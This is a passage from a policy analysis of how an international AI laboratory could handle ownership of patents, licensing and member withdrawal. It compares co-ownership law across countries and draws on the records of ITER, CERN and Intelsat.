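According to the U.S. Department of Energy's copy of the ITER Agreement, the treaty could enter into force only once all seven founders had approved it. If that took more than a year, the signatories were to meet and decide what to do, so a reluctant state could still hope that the others would go ahead without it. The rule also gives members no reason to stay once the treaty is in force, because one member's departure no longer ends the whole project.

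The calculation leaves out several other things that governments care about:

- **Influence.** A member helps to choose the research and can object to plans it dislikes.
- **Staff posts.** ITER must appoint people on their qualifications, but also aim for an adequate distribution of posts in relation to contributions.
- **Contracts.** Under a rule like ESA's geographical return, a state might get 90 of its 100 back in orders. The orders are worth less than 90 to it, because its companies have to do the work.
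- **Prestige.** Ministers like to announce that their country has joined something important.

It also leaves out what else the state could do with the money. If spending 100 on a national laboratory would bring research worth 40 and patents worth 80, a benefit of 110 from spending the same 100 on membership is not enough.

### When members own the results together

The calculation depends on somebody being able to set and collect the outside fee. If the members co-own a patent, national law may leave nobody able to do so. WIPO's *Patent Inventorship and Ownership Issues arising from Collaborative Research and Cross-Border Collaboration* (2024), a study by the UN's intellectual property agency, compares the rules that apply when co-owners have no agreement. The table draws on that study and, for India, on Managing IP's *What is the law around joint patent ownership in India?*

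| Country | Can one co-owner grant an outsider a non-exclusive licence? | Can one co-owner sue an infringer? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No, all must join the lawsuit |
| China | Yes, but it must share the royalties | Only with the others' consent |
| France | Yes, but it must first offer to sell its share to the others | Yes, after telling the others |
| Germany | Only after the co-owners vote | Yes |
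| Japan | No | Yes, for its own share |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, but it must make the others parties |
| India | No | Yes |

The law summarized in this table is not entirely settled. IPWatchdog's *The Default Law of Joint IP Ownership* (2016) reported that Chinese courts generally let one co-owner sue independently.

If the twelve members co-owned patents on the training method, they could undercut one another in the United States. If one member asked the company in the thirteenth state for 80, another could offer the same licence for 60 and a third for 40, so the outside fee could fall almost to nothing, and so could the benefit of membership. Members would also find it hard to sue a company that used the method without permission, because any one of them could block the case by refusing to join.

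In Britain, the problem is that any co-owner can veto a licence. If each of the other eleven members independently had a 95% chance of approving a typical licence, all eleven would approve it only 57% of the time. *Section 36*, part of the official British guidance on patent law, shows that co-owners also need one another's consent to amend the patent. An owner may have to narrow a patent to save it from a legal challenge, so one absent or hostile member could put the whole patent at risk. Australia also requires co-owners' consent for licences, according to Business Queensland's *What are the implications of the joint ownership of a patent?*.

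In Belgium, a court can approve a licence if the co-owners can't agree. That protects an applicant from an unreasonable veto, but it would mean that a national judge would decide a dispute between governments.

Europe's unitary patent, which has the same effect in 18 EU countries, does not remove these differences. Which country's law governs licensing depends on where the applicant has its principal place of business. If there are several applicants, the one named first generally determines the law. A co-owner could license the training method under the French rules if a French institute is named first, but would need consent from the other owners or a court if a Belgian one is. German law applies if the applicant has no place of business in the participating countries, as with a laboratory based only in Geneva.

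Joint applicants are sometimes unable to file a patent legally, because some countries require an inventor or applicant to file there first, usually for national security. If two member states have such a rule, their institutes cannot comply with both without special permission. Giving the patent to a single owner solves this if the rules depend on the applicant's nationality, but not if they depend on where the invention was made.

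Default rules are supposed to reduce the cost of collaboration, but differences between them can create uncertainty and high coordination costs in international partnerships (Gorbatyuk, 2020). A contract to replace them would have to cover more than patents. MARQUES's summary of a worldwide survey by the lawyers' association AIPPI notes that the answers often differ between patents and copyright. IPWatchdog found no statutory rule on co-ownership of trade secrets in China. Members that co-owned secret model weights might therefore have no default rule.

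### One owner or a duty to cross-license

The alternatives are ownership by the organisation and compulsory cross-licensing. Under cross-licensing, each inventor's employer owns the result but must license it to the other members, as ITER's contractors do.

Ownership by the organisation is simpler than cross-licensing between members. If all twelve members made inventions that the others wanted, each would license eleven others, creating up to 132 licensing relationships, compared with twelve under a single owner. WIPO reports that many partners in joint research prefer a single owner because they care more about using an invention than owning it, and each can get a licence suited to its needs.

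Ownership by the organisation is also fairer to states that contribute only money. Paying for research does not make anyone an inventor, so under ordinary patent law a government that funded a twelfth of the laboratory but sent no researchers would own none of the results. An organisation that owns them can still give that government a licence or a share of the income.

Cross-licensing works better when companies bring valuable technology of their own, because a company that has to hand over every improvement to its model may refuse to take part. The agreement should state the licence fee, or at least a maximum, and require binding arbitration of disputes, so that prices are not left open-ended as they are in ITER's commercial licences.

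An AI laboratory could use both, owning what its own staff make, including weights and safety methods, while partner companies and universities keep their inventions and license them to members at a fixed price. Either way, the governing council should approve a public price list in advance instead of voting on each applicant. A company that met the conditions would get its licence automatically, and no member could delay it to win a concession on something else.

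### Why states have joined and left

Intelsat offers the best evidence that access to technology can persuade states to join. According to Forethought, European governments joined mainly for access to the underlying technology and a say in how the system was run. The United States, which already had the technology, wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

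The allies gained more influence over INTELSAT after they joined. The permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40%, and Comsat lost the management of the system, so it is hard to say how much the rights to inventions mattered by themselves. Members' public complaints were often about contracts, as in the records of INTELSAT's 1969 conference.

Where states have left scientific organisations, or threatened to, the main reason has usually been money:

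- Yugoslavia, a founding member of CERN, left in 1961 because it could not afford the contributions.
- Spain left CERN in 1969, also largely because of the cost, and returned in 1983.
- In 1985 a British review led by John Kendrew, EMBL's first Director General, recommended that Britain cut its spending on CERN by about a quarter. Britain stayed, and CERN had to review its own costs.
- The United States pulled out of ITER's design phase in the late 1990s after Congress stopped the funding. The remaining partners cut the planned cost by about half, and the United States returned in 2003.
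- In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave CERN, whose fees took up about 70% of its budget for international research memberships. The chancellor overruled him within two weeks, after protests from scientists.

None of these disputes was mainly about who owned inventions. This is unsurprising at CERN, because a state that leaves loses almost no rights to use the results. Austria stood to lose its scientists' place in the experiments and its reputation, and that was enough to change the government's mind.

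In 2023 Britain decided not to return to ITER and to spend up to £650 million on a domestic fusion programme instead. The government argued that this was better value after Britain's long absence from the European programme. This case is more relevant to AI because the government had a commercial alternative, and a state with strong AI companies might make the same calculation about an international laboratory.

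Politics explains some departures better than money does. The United Nations treaty series records that the Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice in September 1976 that it was leaving Intelsat. The record gives no reason, but the government in Beijing had taken over China's seat at the UN in 1971 and joined Intelsat in 1977. Taiwan left even though Intelsat's treaty did not require members to leave when their status in a UN body changed.

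These cases cannot show that intellectual property is unimportant, because governments rarely publish their full reasons and most of the evidence comes from organisations whose inventions were worth little to their members. Ownership might matter far more in a laboratory whose results could earn billions. But a generous licence probably won't keep members paying if a laboratory's costs have doubled.

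States can also withdraw their support without leaving. The United States fell behind on its cash payments to ITER in the late 2010s but remained a member. An Intelsat member that wanted to set up a separate international satellite system had to consult the other members about the economic harm this could cause, but they could only make a recommendation.

### Whether licences should survive withdrawal

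The treaties of ITER, Intelsat and ESA all let a departing state keep the rights it has acquired, which weakens its reason to stay. Suppose a member contributes 100 a year and gets new safety research worth 40 and a licensing benefit of 30 on new inventions. Its companies also use older inventions, for which outsiders pay 50 a year more than members. If the state would keep its old licences after leaving, staying brings it only 70 a year, so it leaves. If it would lose them, staying also saves its companies 50 a year, which raises the value of membership to 120, so it stays.

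Ending the licences of states that leave would keep some states in, but it would also make others afraid to join. A company might spend years building a product on the laboratory's method, then lose the right to sell it because a newly elected government withdrew. It would have good reason to avoid the method from the start. The penalty would also be nearly impossible to enforce for know-how, because engineers cannot forget what they have learned.

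A stronger objection applies to safety methods, which is that the laboratory would be making AI less safe to protect its budget. If a state left and its companies had to stop using a method that prevents their models from inventing facts, the people who use those models would suffer for their government's decision.

Notice periods and continuing payments are better ways to discourage sudden exits. A member that gives ITER notice in March, for example, stays until the end of the following financial year. INTELSAT's members could leave three months after giving notice, but they lost their votes as soon as INTELSAT received it. INTELSAT could also suspend a member whose payment was three months late and, after another three months, treat it as having withdrawn, though the member kept the rights it had acquired. The ITER Agreement has no article on expulsion.

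An AI laboratory could set different terms for different results:

| What the state had as a member | After it leaves |
|---|---|
| Safety methods | Free use continues |
| Commercial licences already in use | The licence continues, but the member price ends after a few years |
| New inventions and new versions of models | Outsiders' terms |
| Access to secret weights and unpublished tests | Ends at once, and the state returns or deletes any copies |
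| Its duty to license its own inventions to the others | Continues for everything made while it was a member |

Under these terms, a company would never have to withdraw a product because its government had left, although it might eventually pay 80 a year instead of 10. The term in the last row protects the remaining members. Without it, a state could wait until its own institutes had made a valuable discovery, then leave and take the discovery with it.

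The laboratory also needs terms for states that wait to see whether it succeeds before joining. Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States began ITER's detailed design, and the 2006 Agreement then made the finished design available to all seven members, including China, India and South Korea. At Intelsat, by contrast, a new member had to buy its share of the existing assets. An AI laboratory could likewise charge late members for part of the earlier research, but only for results it had not already published.
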